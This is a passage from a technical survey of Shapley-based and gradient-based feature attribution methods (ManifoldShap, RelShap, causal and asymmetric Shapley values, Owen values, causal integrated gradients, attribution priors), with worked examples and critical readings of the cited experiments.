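A fitted normal distribution can return impossible values, such as 2.4 for a life stage coded as 1, 2 or 3. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposes instead to train either a generative model that fills in the missing values or a model that predicts v(S) directly from partly hidden inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, argue that the v(S) model is even harder to train than the model it helps to explain. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, provide R and Python packages for conditional SHAP.

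As in the earlier example with two equal features, even a perfect estimate of the distribution gives credit to a feature that the model ignores. That feature can also get the larger score. Taufiq and colleagues use the function f = x1, with two normally distributed features that have a correlation of 0.85. Suppose x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1.5. Given only x2, the expected value of x1 is 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275. So x2 adds 1.275 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average score of about 0.64. That leaves −0.14 for x1, the only feature the function uses. In their test on 500 points, the ignored feature had the larger score more than 30% of the time. Sarpong and Commey treat marginal and conditional values as answers to different questions, so whether this counts as an error depends on which question is being asked.

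*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proves that conditional SHAP can also be sensitive to the model's outputs on rare inputs. If one applicant in 10,000 is 97 years old, changing the model's output at that age barely affects its accuracy. But the change can still affect the explanation for a 97-year-old, because when conditional SHAP holds age fixed and fills in the other features, it uses only outputs at that age.

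Conditional SHAP does not necessarily make rankings more stable either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two strongly correlated features with equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. It proves that even conditional SHAP can rank the two in opposite orders for equally good models.

### ManifoldShap

The method that Taufiq and colleagues propose, ManifoldShap, fills in missing values as marginal SHAP does and then discards unrealistic results:

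1. Define a region Z of realistic inputs, for example where the estimated density of the data exceeds a threshold. Another option is to train a classifier to tell real rows from scrambled ones.
2. Fill in the missing features from reference rows, ignoring the fixed ones.
3. Average the model's outputs over the completed inputs that lie inside Z.

If g is 1 for inputs inside Z and 0 for inputs outside it, the estimate is

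v(S) = average of f · g / average of g

In the worked example with the age fixed at 35, a perfect classifier gives (35, older) a g of 0 and (35, middle) a g of 1. The estimate is (9 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (0 + 1) = 0, which is correct. If the classifier returns 0.2 for the impossible input, the estimate rises to 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5. If it returns 0 for every completion, the estimate is undefined because the denominator is zero.

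A loose threshold lets in more impossible inputs and brings the scores closer to marginal Shapley values, while a strict one excludes unusual but real cases. A density estimate may rate a 97-year-old applicant and a 35-year-old labelled "older" as equally rare, although only the second is impossible.

Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on the function f = x1 from above. Marginal Shapley values always ranked x1 first, while ManifoldShap ranked x2, which the function ignores, first for 4% of points. They then added 5·x2 to the output, but only outside the region that holds 99.9% of the data. With this change, marginal Shapley values ranked x2 first for more than half of the points, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

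A developer can also deliberately make a model behave differently on unrealistic inputs. In a second test, Taufiq and colleagues built a classifier for criminal defendants that used only race on realistic inputs and only two irrelevant columns on unrealistic ones. The model discriminates by race against every real defendant, yet marginal Shapley values ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. However, the test used the same estimated region Z to determine when the model switched behaviour and which inputs ManifoldShap discarded, whereas an auditor facing a real attack would have to guess the attacker's region.

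### RelShap

Lee and colleagues replace the estimated region with explicit rules. Their method, RelShap, works as follows:

1. Collect rules from the database design, the query and the finished table, and let the user review them.
2. For each coalition, add every feature whose value the rules determine. Fixing the age at 35 also fixes the life stage at "middle".
3. Fill in the remaining features from reference rows, allowing only results that satisfy all the rules.
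4. Average the model's outputs, and reuse the average for any other coalition that leads to the same completions.

Fixing applicant 27's age and filling in from applicant 29 now gives a 35-year-old, "middle", unemployed person with a total of 114. Such a person could exist but need not be typical, because RelShap still takes employment and transactions from applicant 29, who is 63.

The second step is not enough when only the life stage is fixed, at "middle", because the dependency does not determine the age and a reference row can still supply 63. The general definition of RelShap excludes (63, middle), but a two-feature illustration in the paper's appendix reverts to marginal fill-in in this case. In the worked example, that would make the scores −2.5 and 1.5, further from −1 and 0 than the original marginal scores. The software therefore has to apply the rule in both directions.

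When RelShap starts from marginal fill-in and Z contains exactly the inputs that satisfy the rules, its definition is the same as ManifoldShap's. RelShap's advance is to obtain Z from exact rules, which give it a sharp boundary and leave no threshold to tune, but someone has to know or find those rules.

Step 4 saves time without changing the scores. With four features and the rule age → life stage, only 12 of the 16 coalitions are distinct. On TPC-H, a standard test database of suppliers and orders, this step and the other rule handling cut the time per explanation with Kernel SHAP from 6.5 to 1.8 seconds. On a German credit dataset with few usable rules, the time rose from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds.

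### What valid inputs cannot show

A method that evaluates only valid inputs cannot distinguish between models that agree on all of those inputs, and better rules do not remove this limitation. In the earlier example, the model is f(x1, x2) = x2 and x2 = 2·x1 always holds, so a model that computes 2·x1 would give the same output for every valid input. The method must therefore return the same scores for both models. For the instance (3, 6), RelShap gives each feature a score of 3, whether the model computes x2 or 2·x1.

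Exact conditional SHAP gives the same result for two functions that differ only on impossible inputs, and so does ManifoldShap with a perfect region. As with the broken sensor, an auditor can see the difference only if the method evaluates impossible inputs. This may not matter to a loan officer who cares only about real applicants, because both functions give the same output for every real applicant.

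### The controlled test

The test behind the worked example used the same two features and varied the error multiplier from 0 to 10. Lee and colleagues computed exact Shapley values and counted how many coalitions produced an input that broke the rule.

| Method | What it needs besides the model and reference rows | Coalitions that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | nothing | 31.8% |
| Conditional SHAP | an estimated distribution | 4.8% |
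| ManifoldShap | an estimate of which inputs are realistic | 5.1% |
| RelShap | a list of rules | 0% |

As the multiplier rose, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first more often. Conditional SHAP and ManifoldShap were less affected, but still ranked it first for a substantial share of applicants. RelShap gave age the larger score throughout. In versions with four features, and with a similar error added to models trained on two real datasets, RelShap's scores stayed the same as the multiplier rose, provided it had all the relevant rules, while the other methods' scores changed.

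RelShap could hardly have failed, because it enforced the same rule that triggered the error. The comparison with conditional SHAP is also weaker evidence than it appears, because with only these two features, the valid completions have exactly the distribution that conditional SHAP tries to estimate. The 4.8% comes from estimation error, and a simple table of the ages that occur with each life stage would have removed it.

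Ties also complicate the rankings. A "young" applicant is not over 50, so knowing either life stage or age alone brings the expected output to 0. With exact valid completions, each feature gets half the credit. A tiny estimation error can then rank life stage above age, and whether age has a perfect record depends on how one counts ties.

The error term was also very large. It reaches 9, while the model's normal outputs are 0 and 1, and a model that returns a probability could not make an error that size. Without the error, marginal fill-in gives −1 and 0 in the worked example, the same values as the valid completions. Life stage overtakes age only when the multiplier exceeds about 6.7, where the errors are 4 and 6. The test shows that impossible inputs can ruin an explanation, but it doesn't show that ordinary trained models make such large errors on them.

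### Tests on nine datasets

Lee and colleagues then explained ordinary models, from logistic regression to neural networks, on nine datasets. They used three ways of sampling coalitions: Kernel SHAP, plain Monte Carlo sampling and Leverage SHAP, a newer method with accuracy guarantees. To measure how far the rankings moved, they compared each standard explanation with its RelShap counterpart using

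1 − (features in both top threes) / (features in either top three)

The distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 if the two explanations share two of their top three features, and 1 if they share none.

The results below cover only functional dependencies. The share of coalitions that broke a dependency is the average of the figures reported for the three sampling methods.

| Dataset | Features | Dependencies | Coalitions that broke one | Distance between top threes |
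|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon employee access | 9 | 4 | 54% | 0.27 |
| Churn (phone customers) | 20 | 29 | 96% | 0.55 |
| Churn Modelling (bank customers) | 11 | 45 | 90% | 0.30 |
| German Credit | 20 | 6 | 20% | 0.39 |
| SpeedDating | 121 | 58 | 95% | 0.64 |
| TPC-H (suppliers) | 22 | 426 | 98% | 0.63 |
| UW-CSE (students) | 7 | 6 | 5% | 0.34 |
| MovieLens 20M (film ratings) | 5 | 3 | 86% | 0.48 |
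| Synthetic loans | 11 | 19 | 78% | 0.47 |

Coalitions often break known rules about the features, but this doesn't reliably change the explanation. On the bank data, 90% of coalitions broke a rule, compared with only 20% on German Credit, yet the top three features changed less. The effect depends on how the model responds to the impossible inputs.

Lee and colleagues compare the distances with a random baseline from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which scrambles a common ranking to various degrees and measures how far apart the scrambled copies are. The baseline's midpoint is about 0.40 for most of the datasets. The distances are above the midpoint for five of the nine datasets and below it for Amazon, the bank data, German Credit and UW-CSE. Lee and colleagues describe the shifts overall as "well beyond random ranking perturbation", which does not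 fit those four. Hwang and colleagues also caution that their baseline is a reference range and not a test of statistical significance.

A more direct baseline would be a second run of the standard method. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP rankings can change a lot between runs on the same model and instance when the software draws a new sample of 100 reference rows. In their example of a rejected loan, the top three features in one run were all different from those in the other. Lee and colleagues reduced this noise by using more reference rows and enough coalitions for the estimates to settle.

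Some noise or bias seems to remain, because the three sampling methods give different results. They all approximate the same Shapley values, so switching to RelShap should move the rankings by a similar amount under each. But across all the rule settings, the average distance was 0.10 below the baseline with Kernel SHAP, 0.09 above it with Monte Carlo sampling and 0.12 above it with Leverage SHAP. The difference is largest on TPC-H when RelShap also uses the dropped supplier number. There, for one type of model, the top three changed almost completely with Kernel SHAP and Monte Carlo sampling but not at all with Leverage SHAP, so at least one of the methods must be far from the values it is meant to estimate.

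UW-CSE is small enough to include every coalition, and rankings changed there too, so sampling does not explain all the changes. Lee and colleagues call the changes "meaningful corrections", but the real datasets have no known correct ranking, so the term is justified only in the sense that the new scores follow the rules.

### Rules that hold only by chance

RelShap treats every rule on its list as true. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that searching a small table can produce false rules, and their example shows how easily this happens. The six applicants they show all have different transaction totals, so in those rows the total determines age, life stage and employment. Age also determines employment, because the only two applicants of the same age are both unemployed. Neither rule would hold in a larger table.

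The 426 dependencies on TPC-H probably include many of this kind, because most of the columns are totals, averages and balances, which rarely repeat exactly. If just five columns had a different value for every supplier, each would determine the other 21, giving 105 dependencies with a single column on the left-hand side. Of the 426 dependencies, 106 have that form.

False rules of this kind can make an explanation uninformative. If no two rows share a value for any feature, fixing one feature identifies the row and determines all the other features, so v(S) equals the model's prediction for every non-empty coalition S. Each of the n features then gets 1/n of the difference between the prediction and the average, regardless of how the model uses them.

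The option to use dropped identifiers carries the same risk. Applicant 27 is the only 35-year-old in the table, so in this version of RelShap the age alone determines that the applicant is self-employed and has a total of 119. Age then gets credit for the effects of employment and transactions, and would lose that credit if another 35-year-old applied.

Users can delete false rules during the review, but checking hundreds of them takes time and knowledge of the field. A single typing error in the table can also make exact search miss a true rule. Rules from the database design are safer because someone declared them in advance.

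### Effects on the people who read the scores

Lee and colleagues did not test whether RelShap's explanations help anyone make better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It compared eight versions of Shapley values, including marginal and conditional ones. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, judging whether each case was risky. None of the eight versions reliably made their decisions more accurate than showing no explanation.

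Conditional values did raise the odds of a higher confidence rating, by 58%. Marginal values raised them by 11%, which is within the margin of error. This result is worrying because conditional values look more plausible, since they avoid unrealistic combinations of features.

The study is weaker evidence about exact conditional values, because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a network to predict the Shapley values quickly instead of calculating them in full. The network's top feature matched that of a slower, more thorough calculation 80% of the time for marginal values but only 63% for conditional ones. The researchers left out ManifoldShap because methods of that type need generative models or assumptions that rarely suit fast commercial systems.

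## Scores that take in a causal graph or feature groups

The rule x2 = 2·x1 excludes impossible inputs, but it holds whether x1 causes x2 or x2 causes x1. To credit causes, a method needs a causal graph, whose arrows show which features directly cause which others. The graph can change either the orders in which a Shapley method reveals features or how it fills in the missing ones.

The earlier model f(x1, x2) = x2, where x1 causes x2, shows the difference. Take the instance x1 = 1, x2 = 2. Both features average 0, so the scores must add up to 2.

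### Revealing causes before effects

Ordinary Shapley values give every order of the features the same weight. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user choose a weight w(π) for each order π:

φᵢ = Σ_π w(π) · [ v(i and all features before it) − v(all features before i) ]

To build in causal knowledge, Frye and colleagues weight the orders in which features are added. They give equal weight to every order that puts known causes before their effects and no weight to the rest, and the weights add up to 1. They fill in missing features conditionally on the features present.

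In the example, only the order x1, x2 remains. Revealing x1 = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 2, because x2 must then be 2. Revealing x2 doesn't change it further, so the scores are 2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

Ordinary Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy completeness and three other axioms, called linearity, null feature and symmetry. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores. Under the null feature axiom, a feature that never changes v gets a score of zero. Symmetry means that two features that change v equally in every coalition get equal scores.

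Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom and keep the other Shapley axioms. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is a poor requirement when one feature fully determines another, because it forces an even split of credit between a cause and its effect.

The user doesn't need a complete graph. In one test, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on 12 census features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. One in 495 possible orderings of the features meets this condition. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value of any feature, equal to about 3% of the model's accuracy.

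That figure reflects age as well as sex. With conditional fill-in, fixing a person's sex also shifts the expected age if age comes later in the order, so any age difference between the men and women in the sample contributes to the score.

Revealing effects before causes favours immediate causes instead, and gives 0 and 2 in the example. Frye and colleagues use a variant of this order to test for unfair discrimination. If the features a lender may legitimately consider come first, sex gets credit only for influence those features don't account for.

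### Setting features by intervention

Heskes and colleagues keep all orders and change the fill-in:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and colleagues defended marginal fill-in with the same formula, but in their version someone changes only the values entered into the algorithm. Heskes and colleagues imagine changing the features in the real world, where a change in a cause also changes its effects. With a complete causal graph and no hidden common causes, the calculation for one coalition goes as follows:

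1. Hold the features in the coalition at their real values.
2. Go through the missing features from causes to effects, and draw each one from its distribution given its direct causes.
3. Run the model on the results and average the outputs.

In the example, setting x1 to 1 makes x2 equal to 2, so the expected output is 2. Setting x2 to 2 also gives an expected output of 2. Whichever feature is set first gets the full 2, so each feature scores 1 on average. Conditional fill-in gives the same scores here, but the two methods differ for the model f = x1. Conditional fill-in gives each feature 1/2, while causal Shapley values are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, because intervening to set x2 to 2 leaves x1 at its average of 0.

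Causal Shapley values satisfy all four axioms and split into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in output when the feature takes its real value and the distribution of the missing features stays the same. The indirect effect is the change in output due to the shift in that distribution. For f = x2, x1's score is entirely indirect and x2's is entirely direct. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects.

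Few users know the whole causal graph, so the method by Heskes and colleagues also accepts a rough causal order of feature groups, such as season before weather. For each group, the user says whether its features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect each other. If they have a hidden common cause, fixing one feature leaves the others in the group unchanged. Users of shapr, software by Jullum and colleagues, supply the same information.

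Heskes and colleagues compared asymmetric and causal Shapley values on the two 13-degree days from the bike example, 10 October and 3 December 2012, for which their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Asymmetric Shapley values mainly credited the season. Causal Shapley values credited both season and temperature, and differed between the two days. The result looks sensible, but Heskes and colleagues did not test whether it helps users.

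### Four answers for one model

The scores for (x1, x2) in f = x2 depend on both the method and the causal graph:

| What links the features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| x2 causes x1 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| A hidden factor causes both | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Each affects the other | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

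The asymmetric column uses conditional fill-in, as Frye and colleagues do. When a hidden factor causes both features, x1 gets half the credit, even though changing x1 would not affect the output. Combining the restricted orders with fill-in by intervention corrects the scores to (0, 2).

In the first row, the methods disagree because the real effects don't add up to the change in the output. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 2, and so does raising x2 from 0 to 2. These effects sum to 4, but the output changed by only 2. A complete method therefore has to assign the shared credit to the immediate cause, the root cause, or both equally, and the data can't determine which is right.

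Heskes and colleagues suggest that crediting root causes is natural when events follow each other in time, since people tend to blame the first event in a chain. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) objects to both causal and asymmetric Shapley values. Causal Shapley values include the case where someone sets x2 before x1, which is not how the data arose. Asymmetric values avoid that case, but they give x1 the same score whatever value x2 takes. This is a problem when the features interact, since in a model such as x1·x2 the contribution of x1 depends on the actual value of x2.

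### Revealing features group by group

Biologists often know that certain genes belong to the same pathway without knowing which gene affects which. Owen values use this weaker kind of knowledge. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, they are Shapley values calculated only over orders in which the members of each group directly follow one another. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, give the formula:

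ωᵢ = Σ_T Σ_K [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] · [ |K|! (g − |K| − 1)! / g! ] · [ v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K) ]

Here m is the number of groups and g is the size of feature i's group. T runs over all subsets of the other groups, and Q contains every feature in the groups in T. K runs over all subsets of the other features in i's group. The two fractions are Shapley weights, the first between groups and the second within i's group.

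In the earlier model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. Suppose a and b form a group and c stands alone. The permitted orders are abc, bac, cab and cba, and the last feature in each order raises the output from 0 to 1. So c gets 1/2, while a and b get 1/4 each. The group's total is now 1/2, the same as when the group is a single player.

Owen values do not always satisfy symmetry between features in different groups, since a and c play the same role in the model but get different scores. Symmetry within a group and the other three axioms still hold. If every group has one member, Owen values are ordinary Shapley values.

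*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) suggests that Owen values can also credit a pixel that never changes the output on its own but belongs to an important region. However, if adding the pixel doesn't change v in any coalition, its Owen value is zero, because the formula adds up only those changes. Naudot and colleagues also list the null-feature axiom among those that Owen values satisfy.

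Grouping features doesn't prevent impossible inputs either, because the formula splits the group containing the feature being scored, though it keeps the other groups whole. In the earlier loan example, putting age and life stage in one group leaves their scores at −0.25 and −0.75, because the calculation still combines age 35 with "older". Only the group's total of −1 is free of this error.

The scores also depend on how the user groups the features. If b and c form the group instead, a gets 1/2 and c drops to 1/4. Zhou and colleagues argue that standard ways of dividing an image, such as a rectangular grid, cut through objects and make the scores noisy. They propose a way to build nested groups that follow object edges.

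Grouping features saves time. Ordinary Shapley values for 100 features involve about 10³⁰ coalitions, while Owen values for the same features in ten groups of ten involve at most about 5 million.

### Causal integrated gradients

Along their straight path, integrated gradients treat the movements of the features as unrelated. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, write each feature as a function of its causes and of α, the position on the path:

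xᵢ = sᵢ(direct causes of xᵢ) + hᵢ(α)

The function sᵢ predicts the feature from its causes, and hᵢ is the residual, the part that the causes do not explain. For two features where x1 causes x2, the chain rule splits the movement of x2:

dx2/dα = dh2/dα + (∂s2/∂x1) · (dx1/dα)

Multiplying both sides by ∂f/∂x2 and integrating from 0 to 1 turns the left side into the ordinary integrated gradients score of x2. On the right, the first term becomes the direct effect of x2, and the second becomes an indirect effect of x1.

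In the example, s2 = 2·x1 and x1 moves from 0 to 1. The second term is 2 · 1 = 2 all along the path, and the residual stays at 0. x1 therefore gets a score of 2 and x2 gets 0, the same as with asymmetric Shapley values. If x2 were 3 instead of 2, the residual would grow from 0 to 1, and x2 would get a score of 1 for the part that x1 does not explain.

The general formula is

Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (dhᵢ/dα) dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ) · (∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/dα) dα

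where j runs over the features that xᵢ directly causes. In effect, each feature keeps the credit for its residual and passes the rest of its integrated gradients score to its direct causes. No credit disappears, so the scores are still complete.

The causal graph changes how credit is divided among the features, but the method evaluates the model at exactly the same points as integrated gradients, so the path can still pass through impossible inputs. For example, if x2 = x1², the midpoint between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), but x2 should be 0.25 when x1 is 0.5.

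This basic form passes credit only one step up the causal graph. Suppose x1 causes x2, x2 causes x3, and the model returns x3. If x1 = 1, x2 = 2·x1 and x3 = x2, the scores are 0, 2 and 0, so x1 gets no credit even though it determines the other two. Michiels and colleagues also derive a two-step version, which gives 2, 0 and 0. More steps are possible in principle, but their software supports at most two.

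### The surrogate model

The formula requires derivatives of sⱼ, but users who know which gene regulates which rarely know the equation. Michiels and colleagues therefore train a surrogate model to predict each feature from its direct causes. The model learns a separate curve for every arrow in the graph and adds the curves. Each curve combines polynomials, sine and cosine waves, and terms that let it bend sharply at certain points.

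Because each arrow has its own simple curve, the software can calculate ∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ exactly and skip pairs of features without an arrow. To find how the residual changes along the path, it subtracts the surrogate's prediction from the feature's value at each point and compares neighbouring points. This adds a small error, and with 100 steps the scores in the synthetic tests differed from the correct total by about 0.2%.

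Adding up separate curves cannot represent causes that interact, such as two regulators that must both be active for a gene to switch on. Michiels and colleagues found that the errors in indirect effects varied with the product of two interacting causes, as expected, but the errors were typically about 29% whether or not the causes interacted.

### Synthetic data with known effects

For the first experiment, Michiels and colleagues generated random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features. They trained a Lasso, a linear model, to predict a target that depended on 20% of the features. They defined a feature's true effect as the change in expected output from setting it to its real value instead of its baseline, given the values of the features that have no causes in the graph. They measured how well each method's ranking of the features matched the ranking by true effect in 100 samples.

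For features without causes, causal integrated gradients matched the true ranking almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values did nearly as well. Conditional SHAP and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. This result largely follows from the definitions. In a linear system, causal integrated gradients gives a feature without causes a score equal to its full effect, provided the method follows enough steps, whereas causal Shapley values share part of that effect with later features. Causal integrated gradients also did best when the comparison covered all features.

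Both causal methods used the equations that generated the data. In a separate run, causal integrated gradients did almost as well with a learned surrogate.

Michiels and colleagues report that causal integrated gradients took minutes to run where causal Shapley values took hours. They estimated the Shapley values from ten random feature orders per explanation, or only four for the largest graphs, so some of the small gap in accuracy between the methods may be sampling noise. With this sampling, both methods' running times grow with the square of the number of features in the worst case. If each feature has only a few causes, the running time of causal integrated gradients can grow roughly in proportion to the number of features.

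### Simulated gene regulation

The second experiment used Dyngen, a simulator of gene activity in single cells. Michiels and colleagues simulated 10,000 cells with 2,548 genes and trained a neural network to predict how far each cell had developed. A small set of transcription factors drives development in the simulation, so they tested whether these factors would rank at the top. With the correct gene network, causal integrated gradients scored 97.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Following two steps worked better than following one.

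The best existing method was the partition explainer from the SHAP software, which computed Owen values for groups of correlated genes. Michiels and colleagues left out causal Shapley values because they would have taken too long to compute, so the timing comparison comes only from the synthetic data.

Causal integrated gradients had access to the network that generated the data, which alone could push regulators up the ranking. To rule this out, Michiels and colleagues looked at cells going through six different transitions, each with its own transcription factors. Their method ranked the correct factors significantly higher in all six transitions, while Deep SHAP did so in two and integrated gradients in none. This shows that the scores vary from cell to cell. But gene activity also varies between cells, so a score based only on activity and the network might pass the same test. Repeating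 it with an untrained model would show how much the scores depend on what the model learned.

### Cells treated with interferon-β

The third experiment used real blood cells from eight lupus patients. Some of the cells were treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences. A neural network learned to tell treated from untreated cells using 6,941 genes. No true causal graph exists for these genes, so Michiels and colleagues took known regulatory links from the database OmniPath. They removed 3.3% of the links to eliminate loops, which the method can't handle. The final graph had 11,737 links and left almost half of the genes unconnected.

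The reference genes were transcription factors whose inferred activity responded to the interferon treatment. Causal integrated gradients ranked these above other genes much more clearly than Deep SHAP and integrated gradients did, with a test statistic two to three times as large. However, the method shifts attribution from regulated genes to their regulators, so it would tend to rank transcription factors highly whether or not they respond to interferon. Comparing responsive transcription factors with unresponsive ones would be a fairer test.

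The method did worse at finding genes whose activity differed between treated and untreated cells. Such genes made up 34–52% of its top ten, depending on the cell type, compared with 94–100% for the other two methods. Michiels and colleagues argue that regulators often change little while causing large changes in other genes. That is plausible, and the genes found only by their method include STAT1 and STAT2, which are central to the interferon response. But errors in the graph could also lower these percentages, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

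Training the surrogate took 1.8 hours, and scoring 5,090 cells took another two. The training is a one-time cost.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

When x1 causes x2 and the model is f = x2, causal and asymmetric Shapley values and causal integrated gradients all give credit to x1, which the model does not use. Causal Shapley values still satisfy the null-feature axiom because the axiom is defined on the value function v, and setting x1 changes v by changing x2. Michiels and colleagues apply the axiom to the model itself, so they say that their method violates it, even though the behaviour is the same.

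This credit is right about the real system but can mislead someone checking the model. If the sensor that measures x1 breaks, the prediction stays the same, whatever score x1 has. Michiels and colleagues say their method is not meant for debugging.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the causal graph from data and multiplies each feature's contributions by that feature's share of the total causal effect on the target. A feature with no causal path to the target always gets a score of zero, which can hide the model's reliance on it. For example, the mark a hospital prints on its scans does not cause disease, so it would get zero however heavily the model relied on it.

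### When the graph is wrong

Reversing the arrow in the two-feature example changes the causal integrated gradients scores from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Both pairs add up to 2, and the surrogate fits the data perfectly with the arrow in either direction, so checking completeness or the surrogate's accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

Michiels and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by introducing them into the Dyngen network. The table shows how well their method then recovered the transcription factors that drive development. With the correct network, the method scored 97.8.

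| Change to the arrows among the driving genes | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Reversed arrows lowered the scores most, and false arrows lowered them very little. Errors among genes that play no part in development also had little effect, and scores stayed above 96. The synthetic data showed the same pattern. Michiels and colleagues suggest that the surrogate learns to ignore a false arrow because the supposed cause does not help predict the effect.

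This explanation works only if the true causes are also in the graph, as they were in the test with added arrows. Suppose a hidden factor causes both x1 and x2, and the graph wrongly includes an arrow from x1 to x2. Since x1 predicts x2 perfectly, the surrogate relies entirely on x1, and the scores change from (0, 2) to (2, 0). Real databases miss many causes, so false arrows are probably more harmful in practice than in the table. In a separate test on the synthetic data, removing one of a feature's two causes from the graph raised the typical error in indirect effects from about 29% to 74–79%.

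Adding an arrow that has no effect to the causal graph can change asymmetric Shapley values. For example, suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. When the output is 1, each coin gets a score of 1/4. If the user adds an arrow from the first coin to the second, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 1/2, even though the coins are independent. Causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each because setting the first coin does not change the odds for the second. Heskes and colleagues therefore prefer causal Shapley values when the user is unsure of the graph.

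If a method uses a causal graph, changing the graph can change its scores. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* makes this point about methods that restrict the order of features, and proposes altering the graph slightly to see which changes affect the scores. Users can test arrows they doubt in the same way. If reversing one plausible arrow gives another feature the top score, the ranking depends on that arrow's direction as much as on the model.

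## Training a model to give explanations that fit prior knowledge

A causal graph or a grouping of features changes how a method scores a finished model, but not the model itself. If the model relies on the mark that one hospital prints on its scans, better scores will not stop it. An attribution prior uses the knowledge earlier, as a penalty that pushes the model's attribution scores towards what prior knowledge expects. Training then minimises

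prediction error + λ · Ω(scores)

The function Ω turns the scores into a single penalty, which is low when they fit expectations, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training. The penalty is most useful when several models fit the training data equally well, because it can then steer training towards one whose scores fit expectations, with little loss of accuracy.

### Right for the right reasons

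In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed the first penalty of this kind. One of their motivating examples is a model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma are at greater risk, but hospitals had given them better care.

In their method, an expert fills in a table A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is

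λ · Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )²

where ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k. It shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features and leaves the others alone. Ross and colleagues decided against enlarging the gradients of relevant features, because even these should be small when an input is far from the boundary between classes.

Their best-known test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. With a penalty on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on images without squares.

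In another test, two rules separated the classes equally well, one based on the corner pixels of an image and the other on the top row. The network always learned the corner rule until Ross and colleagues penalised it for using the corners, and then it learned the top-row rule. They had to mark the corners on about 5% of the images, or on only 50 images if every training batch included marked examples.

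λ is hard to choose because held-out data often contain the same misleading feature, so accuracy on them can't show which value is best. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the penalty and the prediction error are about the same size. If λ is far too large, the model predicts no better than chance.

### Expected gradients

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the model's weights at every training step, so the explanation score must be differentiable and quick to compute. Plain gradients meet both conditions but miss effects where the output has flattened out. Integrated gradients capture these effects but need many gradient calls per explanation. They are still used for text classifiers. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) adds a penalty that aligns a compact model's integrated gradients for each word with scores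 from an outside source.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, made this kind of score cheaper with expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

The baseline x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1, so one gradient call gives a rough estimate. For example, if f(t) = t², t = 2 and the baseline is 0, the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2 when α is 0.25 and 2 × 3 = 6 when α is 0.75. The average of these two estimates is 4, which is the true score.

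Erion and colleagues found that one sample per example was enough for training on images, because the errors average out over many steps. They used 10 samples for genes and 100 for health data. The errors average out exactly for the scores, but not for every penalty on them. For example, if the true score is 4 and two equally likely estimates are 2 and 6, squaring the estimates gives an average penalty of 20, whereas squaring the true score gives 16. A squared penalty therefore also discourages variation between samples.

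### Penalties for images, genes and health records

Marking individual features as irrelevant is often impractical. For three kinds of data, Erion and colleagues instead wrote penalties that describe how the features' scores should relate to each other.

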